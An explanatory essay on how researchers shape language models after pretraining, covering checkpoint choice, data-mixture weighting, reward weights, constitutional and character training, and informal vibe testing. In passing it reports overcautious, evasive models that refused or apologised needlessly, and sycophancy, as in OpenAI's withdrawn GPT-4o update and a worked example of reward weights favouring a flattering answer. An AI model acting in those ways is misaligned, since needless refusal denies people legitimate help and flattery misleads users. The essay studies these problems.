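# Researcher judgment in checkpoint selection, data mixtures and informal model testing

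## The decisions researchers make after pretraining

After pretraining, the first and largest phase of a language model's training, an AI developer's staff make many decisions before release. They choose what further data to train the model on, which training settings to use, and which saved version to keep, and they judge whether the model seems right when they talk to it. Developers publish few of these decisions. They matter more than they used to because AI models now do much of the comparing and grading of answers that paid annotators once did.

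In pretraining, the first phase, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. SmolLM3, a small model from the AI company Hugging Face, was pretrained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A pretrained model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after that, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

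### Three kinds of training

Almost every post-training pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response they approve of, and train the model to reproduce that response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT, says the responses come from "humans or existing models". For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 2.3 million examples, and other companies' models generated most of the responses.

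Fine-tuning of this sort trains a model to imitate examples, which helps only up to a point. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of building SmolLM3, explains that a model which only copies examples has no signal for what counts as better. Preference training provides that signal. Each prompt comes with two responses, one marked as preferred, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind and less likely to produce the other. *Olmo 3* reports an experiment that compares the two methods. The team took a model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks and fine-tuned it further on answers from a strong outside model, and the average fell to 64.5. The same answers did help when the team paired them with bad ones from a much smaller model and trained their model to prefer the strong ones, which raised the average to 72.9.

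In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and each one receives a score, called the reward signal. The weights are then updated to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. No such program exists for open-ended conversation, and the Olmo team had another language model grade each response between 0 and 1. Most developers combine several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer.

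Not every model goes through all three. Hugging Face left reinforcement learning out of SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time.

### AI feedback and constitutional training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of reinforcement learning for assistants, paid workers read two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate preference model to predict those marks and use its predictions as the reward. The method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

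In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to train an assistant without using labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. It usually gave such answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using a written principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this with principles drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution", and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

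In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which better fitted a principle. These answers replaced the crowd workers' marks. The researchers then trained a preference model on the comparisons and used it as the reward, as usual. Judgments made by a model instead of a person are called AI feedback. Constitutional training is any training in which a model judges or revises responses by written principles, and Anthropic's character training is a variant aimed at traits such as curiosity.

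The method worked, at least by the researchers' chosen measure, as crowd workers who compared the finished assistants preferred the constitutional one to those trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues also saw a gain in openness, because people can read ten principles but can't take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. But they acknowledged that using AI to supervise AI means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

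The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight in the process. That is fair if it refers only to labels for harm, but it misrepresents how much people were involved. The training still used human labels for helpfulness. The researchers also chose the prompts, the recipe and the roughly ten principles, which they say they selected in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They plotted how helpful and how harmless their models were at successive steps of reinforcement learning. Both scores shift during training, so whoever chooses which step to use also decides how much of one quality to trade for the other, and no principle in the constitution specifies how to make that choice.

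The method has since spread through more of the pipeline. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and explained that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude produces much of the training material, including sample conversations, responses in line with the document, and rankings of possible responses. The company added that the resulting models may not always live up to the text. Anthropic also still uses human labellers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers whose tasks include choosing between responses. AI feedback has therefore replaced part of the human labelling, but Anthropic does not disclose in the card how large that part is.

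### What is left for staff to decide

Researchers first decide which data sources to include and what share each one gets. In the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, one collection of mathematics problems makes up about a third of all examples, while the main multilingual collection makes up about 4 percent. Whatever tests the team ran, those proportions reflect a judgment about what the model is for. Researchers make a similar judgment later, when they decide how much a correct answer should count relative to a likeable one in the reward signals. OpenAI acknowledges that this relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

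Researchers also choose the hyperparameters, which are training settings that the model does not learn. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Training may break down if the rate is too high, and the model barely changes if it is too low. Another hyperparameter is the number of epochs, or passes over the data. For its first trial runs of SmolLM3, the Hugging Face team used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a single epoch, then later varied both.

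Staff also decide how many runs to pay for. Two runs with the same data and settings still produce somewhat different models if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The Olmo team repeated a late phase of pretraining for their 32-billion-parameter model with a different seed, and the two runs scored 38.4 and 39.3 on code. Researchers could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a better data mixture.

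Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. The first release of the large Olmo 3 reasoning model had gone through 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as version 3.1. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on a test of general chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped because it ran short of computing power, and reported that performance was still improving.

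During a training run, the software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone with the file can run. A run of 1,000 steps that saves every 100 steps produces ten checkpoints, and the last may not be the best. A whole project can produce many more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, announces the release of "thousands of intermediate checkpoints". A checkpoint that the team is considering for the next stage, or for release, is called a candidate.

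To compare candidates fairly, a team needs questions that the model has not trained on. Suppose it has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers. It might train on 9,000 and keep back 1,000, on which it scores every candidate. Those 1,000 are the validation set. Careful teams hold back something further for the very end, because a recipe that they have adjusted again and again to suit one set of questions may owe part of its score to the adjusting. While teaching Olmo 3 to handle long documents, its developers steered by one suite of tests, RULER, and kept a second, HELMET, out of their decisions until they had final checkpoints to measure. (The two suites overlap a little, as they admit.)

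Instead of picking one checkpoint, the team can merge several by averaging their weights to make a new model. This often helps. For example, the Olmo 3 reasoning model that came out of fine-tuning was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates.

After scoring the candidates, staff put questions to those that remain and judge the answers by impression, which developers call vibe testing or a vibe check. At OpenAI, experienced model designers do this, and the company concedes that it involves "an element of judgment and taste". OpenAI also shows promising candidates to a small number of users and compares their reactions with reactions to the current model.

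The last decision is whether to release the model. This is a separate decision because the evidence can conflict, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had found slightly off, then withdrew it days later. Release decisions are also frequent. In the year after GPT-4o first appeared, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had tested individually.

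### One model out of 150

A made-up but modest example gives a sense of scale. A team is fine-tuning a model and wants to try 3 data mixtures. For each mixture it tries 5 learning rates, which makes 15 runs, and each run saves 10 checkpoints:

3 × 5 × 10 = 150 candidates.

The team will release one of them. Many of the 150 are nearly identical, since two neighbouring checkpoints from one run have had almost the same training, so the team is choosing among fewer than 150 distinct characters. But the count also leaves out many options. Repeating every run with a second random seed would double it to 300, and merging any two of the original 150 in equal parts would give 11,175 further models to consider. Fine-tuning is also only one stage. A team that repeats the exercise in preference training will look at another 150 candidates, all descended from the one it kept the first time, and will never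 learn how the other 149 would have turned out.

Talking to 150 models for twenty minutes each would take 50 hours, and twenty minutes is a short time to get to know a model that will answer questions on medicine, software and grief. Researchers therefore use automatic scores to narrow the candidates, then talk to those that remain. When the Olmo team fine-tuned its reasoning model, it swept over learning rates, used benchmark scores to find the best candidates, and only then asked the vibe-test questions. This order is sensible and probably unavoidable, but if the most honest or least sycophantic of the 150 models did slightly worse at mathematics, researchers may never have talked to it.

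The researcher's choice also differs in kind from the one annotators used to make. When a crowd worker marks the wrong response, the error affects one label among tens of thousands, and the others mostly outweigh it. But when a researcher keeps candidate 83 over candidate 112, every user of the released model gets candidate 83 and has no way of knowing that 112 existed. Readers can learn little about the rejected models even from published tests. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training for the most serious risks, but the results in its system card for Claude Opus 5 come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise.

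So people are involved at every step of a pipeline that can look almost automatic from a description of its feedback. Whether this puts the model under human oversight depends on their knowledge, power and accountability. They may not know enough, since a benchmark average and an afternoon of conversation are weak evidence of how a model will treat millions of strangers. They may know enough but lack the power to stop a release when a deadline or a favourable user test favours going ahead. Or they may have both the knowledge and the power, but answer to nobody outside the company, or even outside the team, for how they used them.

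## Anthropic's account of researchers checking character traits

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (June 2024) describes how the company trains its Claude models to have a personality. The model generates all the training data described in the post, but according to one sentence in the post, staff check by hand what each trait does. Developers rarely describe this work, though Anthropic has also disclosed other ways its researchers adjust training.

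### How character training works

Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One begins "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear", and others give the model facts about itself, such as that it can't remember past conversations. Claude then writes messages a user might send on topics relevant to a trait. The researchers show it the traits, and it writes several responses to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits.

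Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings. In constitutional training, that model's scores serve as the reward signal, though the post leaves out this last step.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so if Claude ranked four responses to each of 1,000 messages, the preference model would have 6,000 comparisons to learn from, and nobody would have to read them. Anthropic says the training works "without the need for human interaction or feedback".

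Two paragraphs later, though, the company calls constructing and adjusting the traits "a relatively hands-on process" that relies on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". The two statements are compatible because people write the list of traits and revise it after seeing its effects, but don't rank the responses. Willison (2024), a software developer who quoted the passage on his blog, similarly interpreted it as describing a process that still needs a lot of human intervention, but much less than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

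The newsletter Big Technology, which interviewed Amanda Askell, the head of Anthropic's character work, reports instead that people write both the messages and the responses. This account may describe a different stage of training or a different time. Anthropic's own description is the better source for the 2024 method.

### What the checks involve

The sentence about hands-on work shows that researchers look at how a trained model behaves, not just at the text of the traits, and they seem to go trait by trait. To see how a trait changes behaviour, they need to compare the new model with another, presumably one trained without the trait or with an earlier version of it. So for at least some traits, researchers compare two or more models and decide which is better.

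Anthropic leaves out almost every other detail of the checks. It doesn't identify the researchers or say whether the person who wrote a trait also judges its effect. It doesn't define "closely", which could mean reading ten conversations or ten thousand. It gives no threshold at which a side effect becomes bad enough to change a trait, and it mentions no record that would let a later team find out why a trait was dropped. It's also unclear whether staff repeat the checks after combining all the traits, which matters because even 20 traits form 190 pairs that might interact.

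Anthropic's account doesn't say what standard researchers used to judge a trait, and this is its most important omission. A researcher might ask whether the trait appears more often, whether it appears in the right contexts, or whether the new model is more enjoyable to talk to. Anthropic does warn against the last of these. Many people found Claude 3, the first model with character training, more engaging than its predecessors, but the company wrote that this wasn't the main goal and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait.

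For some traits, no check could settle what the right behaviour is. Anthropic had previously trained models to say that they are not sentient. In character training, it instead trained them to say that such things are hard to tell. Researchers can check that the model now expresses uncertainty, but they have to decide for themselves whether it should.

### A trait that goes too far

Suppose, for example, that researchers add the trait "I tell people when I think they have made a mistake." They write 200 test messages, 80 with an error and 120 without, and keep them out of training. Before training, the model points out the error in 36 of the 80 and wrongly objects to 6 of the 120.

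After the first round of training, the model catches 68 errors but objects to 30 messages that needed no correction. The researchers read those 30 and find the model disputing matters of taste and correcting the grammar of someone describing a bad day at work. The rankings probably caused this. Claude ranked responses by how well they fit the trait, so a response that displayed the trait too eagerly could still come first.

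The researchers rewrite the trait as "I point out mistakes that matter to what the person is trying to do" and train again. In a third round, they keep this wording but halve the training data for the trait.

| Version | Errors caught (of 80) | Wrong objections (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 | 6 |
| First round | 68 | 30 |
| New wording | 60 | 15 |
| New wording, half the data | 56 | 9 |

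The third version misses four more errors than the second but makes six fewer wrong objections. Which version is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wrong objection, which the trait doesn't specify. The third is better if they are equally bad, but the second is better if a missed error is twice as bad. The proportion of messages that contain errors also matters, and it differs between real use and the test set. If only one message in ten contains an error, then over 1,000 messages the third version would miss 5 more errors and make 45 fewer wrong objections, so it would be better unless a missed error is more than nine times as bad as a wrong objection.

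The difference between 15 and 9 wrong objections could easily be due to chance. After three rounds of adjusting to the same 200 messages, the researchers would also need new messages to know how well the trait works.

Even a good set of test messages might be too narrow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, reports that training Claude on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a trait about correcting mistakes might make the model less patient with people who have made none, and counting the errors it catches would not reveal this.

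### Adjustments in Anthropic's published experiments

Anthropic's research papers give more detail about such adjustments than the post on character. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and also had to decide how much weight to give an AI's judgments. Their feedback model compared pairs of responses and assigned a probability to each choice, and they used these probabilities as targets for the preference model. When the researchers let the feedback model reason in writing first, it usually committed to one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

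The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to a fixed range. A range of 20 to 80 percent helped slightly, and they settled on 40 to 60 percent because it helped more. In the usual kind of preference model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that the first is better. A label of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and a label of 60 percent to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The limit therefore shrinks this gap to less than a tenth of its size, and it makes a label of 65 percent count as much as one of 99 percent. The AI still picked the better response, but the researchers decided how strongly its pick would affect training. They list the limit among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to help, which suggests that they chose it at least partly by reading the results.

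The researchers also describe a loop much like the one in the hypothetical example. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" when responding to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses and judged that the models' behaviour improved.

The researchers' instructions to crowd workers also affected the main result. They asked the workers to compare the finished assistants and to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. They had trained the older assistant on harm labels from workers with different instructions, who had probably rewarded evasive responses. The new standard is reasonable, since canned refusals are unhelpful, but the researchers suspect that the change lowered the older assistant's score, which would explain some of the constitutional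 assistant's lead.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the results into a public constitution, then trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* lists the judgment calls involved, including whom to recruit and which statements to merge, and the team comments that such decisions are "typically undisclosed or under-discussed".

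The team called the first models "annoying". One replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. The team traced the problem to the preference model, which had been trained on so many examples about harmlessness that it rewarded harmless responses far more than helpful ones. They reduced the weight of those examples in training, guided by human evaluations, and the models improved. Without this change, the model trained on the participants' rules would have been close to unusable. The participants had cast 38,252 votes on the rules but did not vote on the weight. Anthropic does not report the old or new weight.

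The team also realised, too late to fix it, that some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts they had used to train both models. A principle can't shape a model much if no prompt is relevant to it. Character training has a similar risk, because Claude writes the messages on which it practises each trait. The team doubted that they could have done the training without close help from the method's original developers, so some of the knowledge needed to adjust these models evidently wasn't in the published paper.

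### Checking a model against a long document

A researcher with a list of traits can remove one, train the model again and see what changes. This is harder with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which replaced a list of standalone principles with about 20,000 words of explanation whose passages depend on each other. In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed the constitution's use in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Claude turns out too cautious, staff can't easily tell which paragraph is responsible, or whether the text is responsible at all.

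When Anthropic announced the constitution, it mentioned evaluations in general terms but didn't explain how staff compare a trained model with the text. In the constitution, the company calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it brings out. This incentive matters for any check that depends on a researcher's impression, because the researcher works for a company that benefits when users like the model.

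Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude departs from the document, for example in its system cards. Those cards mostly cover the finished model, so they contain little about which adjustments staff tried and rejected.

### Measuring the effect of a trait

Outside researchers have built a more systematic version of the check. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements per persona and revised them after testing early models. Their training method differs from Anthropic's. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, played each persona to produce good responses, and preference training taught the small model to favour these over its own ordinary responses. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on 12,000 texts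 in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then responded to an ordinary user's message, and a judge model guessed which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such guesses, the researchers calculated a rating for every trait, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and compared the ratings before and after training. These ratings can distinguish personas that would seem alike in conversation. The loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing both made the model less arrogant, but the flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and was less sycophantic. Training also suppressed traits that the written statements never mentioned, so researchers have good reason to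 test for more than the trait they meant to add.

The method still leaves much to researchers' judgment. Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious persona caused notable losses on standard benchmarks. But in their own figures, one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 on TruthfulQA after training on the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell people hard truths. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The standard errors are just over one point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The same model gained more than ten points on another test, but a team that cared most about truthfulness might well have rejected that version. Another weakness is that the judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, the model whose responses the small models had learned to imitate. The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend adding human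 raters.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which measured the values Claude expressed in a sample of 309,815 conversations where users had given it a subjective task. The sample was divided equally among three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, each response expressed. The researchers then reduced the labels to four scales, including one from deference to caution and one from warmth to rigour, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

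Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Claude Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. On the scale from deference to caution, their averages were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time. Someone who scored 20 conversations with each model and compared the averages would put the models in the wrong order about one time in nine. The reliability of a trait check therefore depends a good deal on how many conversations staff read, and Anthropic did not give that number in 2024.

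Anthropic points out that the results agree with the impressions of its staff and users, who had described Opus 4.7 as honest and humble or complained that it hedged. This agreement supports informal judgment only weakly, because Anthropic doesn't state in the post how many staff gave impressions or whether they did so before seeing the results. The Decoder also reported that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels for all three. It added that the four scales capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after the controls.

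The researchers also did not establish what caused the differences. They think decisions in character training are likely among the causes, and they hope to trace the differences to specific choices. They propose adjusting character training and then measuring whether Claude's values shift as expected, and running the same measurement before each release. The company concedes that until this study it could shape Claude's values in training "but not reliably observe in deployment" what they were. Any checks its researchers carried out in 2024 lacked this kind of evidence about how the released model treats its users.

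The study also found that Claude's behaviour differed between languages in ways nobody at Anthropic had deliberately chosen. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, and it was most cautious in English. Two people who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian may therefore get different impressions of its quality. A researcher who checks a new trait only in English would see little of the warmth and deference that Claude shows in Arabic.

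## Choosing and weighting the training data

A team can change a model's character without writing down any traits, because every source of training data makes some kinds of response more likely. It is hard to predict a source's effect by reading it. For example, Hugging Face warns that training on scientific papers, despite how good they look as material, can make a small model worse, apparently because they are so specialised and narrow in style. Developers therefore test sources by experiment, but they still have to decide which of the resulting scores matter.

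### Adding one source at a time

To build the fine-tuning data for its reasoning model, the Olmo team started with a base mix of 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, a public collection of mathematics, science and code problems with written-out reasoning. A model trained on this mix did well enough on reasoning tests to serve as a baseline, and it took far less compute to train than one trained on the full data. The team then trained a separate model for each further category, using the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from that category. For code, the new examples replaced the code already in the base mix.

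*Olmo 3* gives the results on nine benchmarks. The table below shows the average and three of the nine: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; CHE, a coding test; and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the quality of chat responses.

| Training data | Average of nine | IFEval | CHE | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 19.0 |
| Base + Aya (multilingual) | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
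| Base + WildChat and OpenAssistant (chat) | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Base + Persona IF (precise instructions) | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Base + safety data | 40.9 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
| Base + Synthetic 2 (mostly mathematics) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Base with Nemotron code | 34.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 16.6 |
| Base with Python Algorithms code | 36.9 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 18.1 |

Persona IF nearly doubled the model's score for following instructions but lowered its CHE score by ten points. Every other change except Synthetic 2 also lowered the CHE score.

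The team found that each dataset generally helped on at least one benchmark, so it included at least part of every dataset it had tested in the final mix. This standard is easy to meet by chance, because a dataset with no real effect has about an even chance of scoring above the baseline on any one test. If the nine tests were independent, such a dataset would beat the baseline on at least one of them about 511 times in 512. Both code datasets lowered the average score, yet the final mix for the smaller Olmo model contains 113,777 examples from one and 466,677 from the other.

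There are decent reasons for overruling the average here. The Python data raised the score on a second coding test from 34.7 to 37.8. The team also ran these experiments on a checkpoint from the previous generation, Olmo 2, and adding sources one at a time doesn't show how they work in combination. But weighing these reasons took judgment, and a different team could have dropped both datasets after seeing the same table.

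The experiments also give little guidance on how much of each source to use. The team ran several rounds of tests on combined mixes, but *Olmo 3* gives no formula for turning the scores into the final shares. Some of the shares did not come from these tests. The mathematics collection, which makes up a third of the data, repeats each problem up to 16 times with different responses because OpenThoughts3 did and the Olmo team kept the repetition. Its 752,997 examples therefore cover only about 47,000 different problems. The persona-based instruction data has 223,123 examples, more than twice as many as Synthetic 2, even though Synthetic 2 produced the higher average. The limited supply of Synthetic 2 may explain part of this.

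Researchers also shape a mixture by what they remove. The Olmo team filtered out responses that mentioned other AI developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". It also cut back on requests for images, which the model can't produce, and on what the team considered too many basic greetings. It reported that this "qualitatively improves model behavior". To judge the effect, staff wrote their own questions for vibe tests. None of the nine benchmarks in the table would detect a change in the model's political outlook, so for that filter the team had to rely on its own view of what the model should be like.

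### The weights inside an average

On the plain average, Synthetic 2 beats Persona IF by 47.3 to 45.9. A team that cares especially about following instructions might count IFEval twice, which gives ten scores instead of nine:

Synthetic 2: (425.4 + 53.4) / 10 = 47.9

Persona IF: (413.6 + 70.4) / 10 = 48.4

The first number in each bracket is the sum of the nine scores, and the second is the extra IFEval score. Persona IF now scores higher, although neither model has changed. It leads by 17.0 points on IFEval and trails by 28.8 points on the other eight tests together, so it wins whenever IFEval has more than about 1.7 times (28.8 / 17.0) the weight of each other test.

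It would be a mistake to think that the plain average avoids this choice. Two of the nine tests measure coding and only one measures chat, so the plain average treats coding as twice as important. *Olmo 3* sorts its benchmarks under six headings when it presents finished models: mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. If the team had averaged within each heading first and then across the six, Persona IF would have led by 49.4 to 49.0. Nobody needs to have a special fondness for instruction following to get this result, only a different and equally natural way of doing the sum. (A gap of 0.4 could also be chance, which is a further reason not to let an average settle the matter.)

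The choice of mix also affects some benchmark scores more than others. Across the eight mixes, IFEval scores range from 26.6 to 70.4, while scores on the mathematics test only range from 72.1 to 82.0. A plain average therefore favours data that helps with IFEval.

The safety data raised the average by 1.7 points, almost entirely because the AlpacaEval score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The team added this data to improve how the model handles harmful requests, but the table includes no safety benchmark. Safety therefore had no weight in the average, and the table doesn't show whether the data improved it. The team did test safety on finished models, and its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 65.8 after fine-tuning and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. But those scores reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't establish whether the share of safety data in the final mix, about 4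 percent, was too low or too high.

The Olmo team tested how favouring one set of skills in a late phase of pretraining would affect others. It trained one model on a mixture heavy in mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, with no question-answering or instruction data. Compared with the mixture the team eventually used, this one raised the mathematics score from 57.3 to 60.8 and the code score from 31.2 to 35.6, but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology from 77.4 to 69.6. The team kept the more even mixture and called it "a healthy balance". Someone who only wanted a programming assistant could reasonably have chosen the mixture heavy in mathematics and code.

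### Counting tokens or counting examples

A source's share of a mixture depends on the unit. For its first fine-tuning runs of SmolLM3, Hugging Face combined six datasets, half of which contained long written-out reasoning:

| Dataset | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SystemChats | 35.2% | 28.2% |
| Tülu 3 Personas IF | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Everyday Conversations | 2.3% | 0.8% |
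| SystemChats, with reasoning | 28.4% | 38.6% |
| Everyday Conversations, with reasoning | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| s1k-1.1, with reasoning | 0.9% | 10.8% |

The last dataset contributes a negligible share of the examples, but its share of the tokens is twelve times as large because its responses are so long. The three reasoning datasets make up 31 percent of the examples and 53 percent of the tokens. A researcher who looked only at the first column would think the model was mostly learning to give direct answers. During fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of a response, so a long response normally has more influence than a short one. Hugging Face therefore advises teams to balance their mixtures by tokens.

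Weighting all domains equally can mean giving each the same number of tokens or the same number of examples, and the choice can matter a great deal. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tried both when they fine-tuned three models on data from six domains, including code, safety and general chat. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the version with equal tokens scored 71.3 on a coding test, while the version with equal examples scored 51.2. Equal tokens also gave a higher average over all tests, 63.6 to 60.2. But for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, equal examples did slightly better, 68.5 to 67.6, so a team can't assume that the better unit for one model will be better for another.

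A well-measured mixture can still have the wrong contents. Hugging Face first fine-tuned SmolLM, an earlier model in the series, on WebInstruct, which it describes as a great dataset on paper. When staff talked to the model, it was so focused on science that it responded with equations to greetings like "How are you?". They therefore created the Everyday Conversations dataset, which they consider crucial for teaching small models basic chat. A tiny share of such data can have a large effect, as the plain version of this dataset accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens in the SmolLM3 mixture above. The Olmo team, which drew on a large store of real conversations, had the opposite problem and removed greetings. The right number of greetings depends on what else is in the data.

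### Reward weights

In reinforcement learning, researchers make the same kind of choice when they decide how much each reward signal counts. Imagine two responses to a user's business plan. A blunt one scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for how much users like it, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If liking has a weight of w and accuracy has the rest, the total rewards are:

Blunt: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w

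Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The two are equal when w is 0.375. Training makes the blunt response more likely when w is lower and the flattering response more likely when w is higher. Moving the weight from 0.35 to 0.40 therefore reverses what the model learns from this pair, though a researcher may think of it as a small adjustment. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the balance of its signals by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings to the training of GPT-4o.

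Researchers can also set the balance between subjects by choosing how many prompts to include on each. The Olmo team's data for reinforcement learning contains about 30,200 prompts on following precise instructions, 30,200 on mathematics, 23,100 on code and 21,400 on general chat. The team aimed for roughly equal amounts, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following because training on those had seemed most effective in separate trials.

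Using equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts doesn't guarantee that both influence the model equally. In the Olmo team's method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's score is compared with the average for that prompt. If half the responses to a mathematics problem are right, the right ones score 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If a judge model scores chat responses between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7, no response differs from the average by more than 0.1. Other things being equal, the mathematics prompt would then have up to five times as much influence on the model's weights. Some versions of the algorithm correct for this by dividing each difference by the spread of the scores. The Olmo team left that step out because it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. That is a sound technical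 reason, but leaving the step out also affects how much chat counts relative to mathematics.

The scoring rules also involve choices of this kind. For code, the team tried rewarding a program by the fraction of test cases it passes, and also tried giving 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

The prompts may reflect the tastes of a few enthusiastic users. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general samples, the team found that a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and one called Monika 1,243 times, because people often use chatbots for role-play. The team limited every character to ten appearances. Without that limit, a fair amount of the model's general conversation training would have been role-play as a handful of fictional characters.

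Mixing the domains seems to protect a model from learning one skill at the expense of the others. When the Olmo team trained on precise instructions alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. With all the domains mixed, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. However, the team couldn't test many mixtures because each run was long and expensive. It developed a mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter model for lack of time and computing power.

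### Searching for a mixture automatically

Several methods replace part of this guesswork with calculation. DoReMi (2023) adjusts each data source's share while training one or two small models, then uses the resulting mixture to train a large one. RegMix (2024) trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts a chosen target from the shares, and uses the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted result.

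The Olmo team used a descendant of RegMix to choose its pretraining data, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe and test in detail. They recommend at least three small training runs for every source plus three more, so dividing web text into 24 topics requires 75 runs. Each run trains a model of 30 million parameters. Rankings of mixtures at this size agreed well with rankings for models of 1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.90, but models of 1 million parameters were much less reliable (0.73). For each test, the researchers then fit the formula

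predicted score = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m sources and the other letters are numbers estimated from the runs. The score measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, so lower is better. Finally, a computer finds the shares with the lowest average predicted score.

In a test with 64 sources, the best mixtures the search found did about 12 percent better than one that weighted each source by its size. But that figure depends on which tests the researchers chose to average. They used 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and counted the parts of a large benchmark as separate tests, so benchmarks with many parts count for more in the average.

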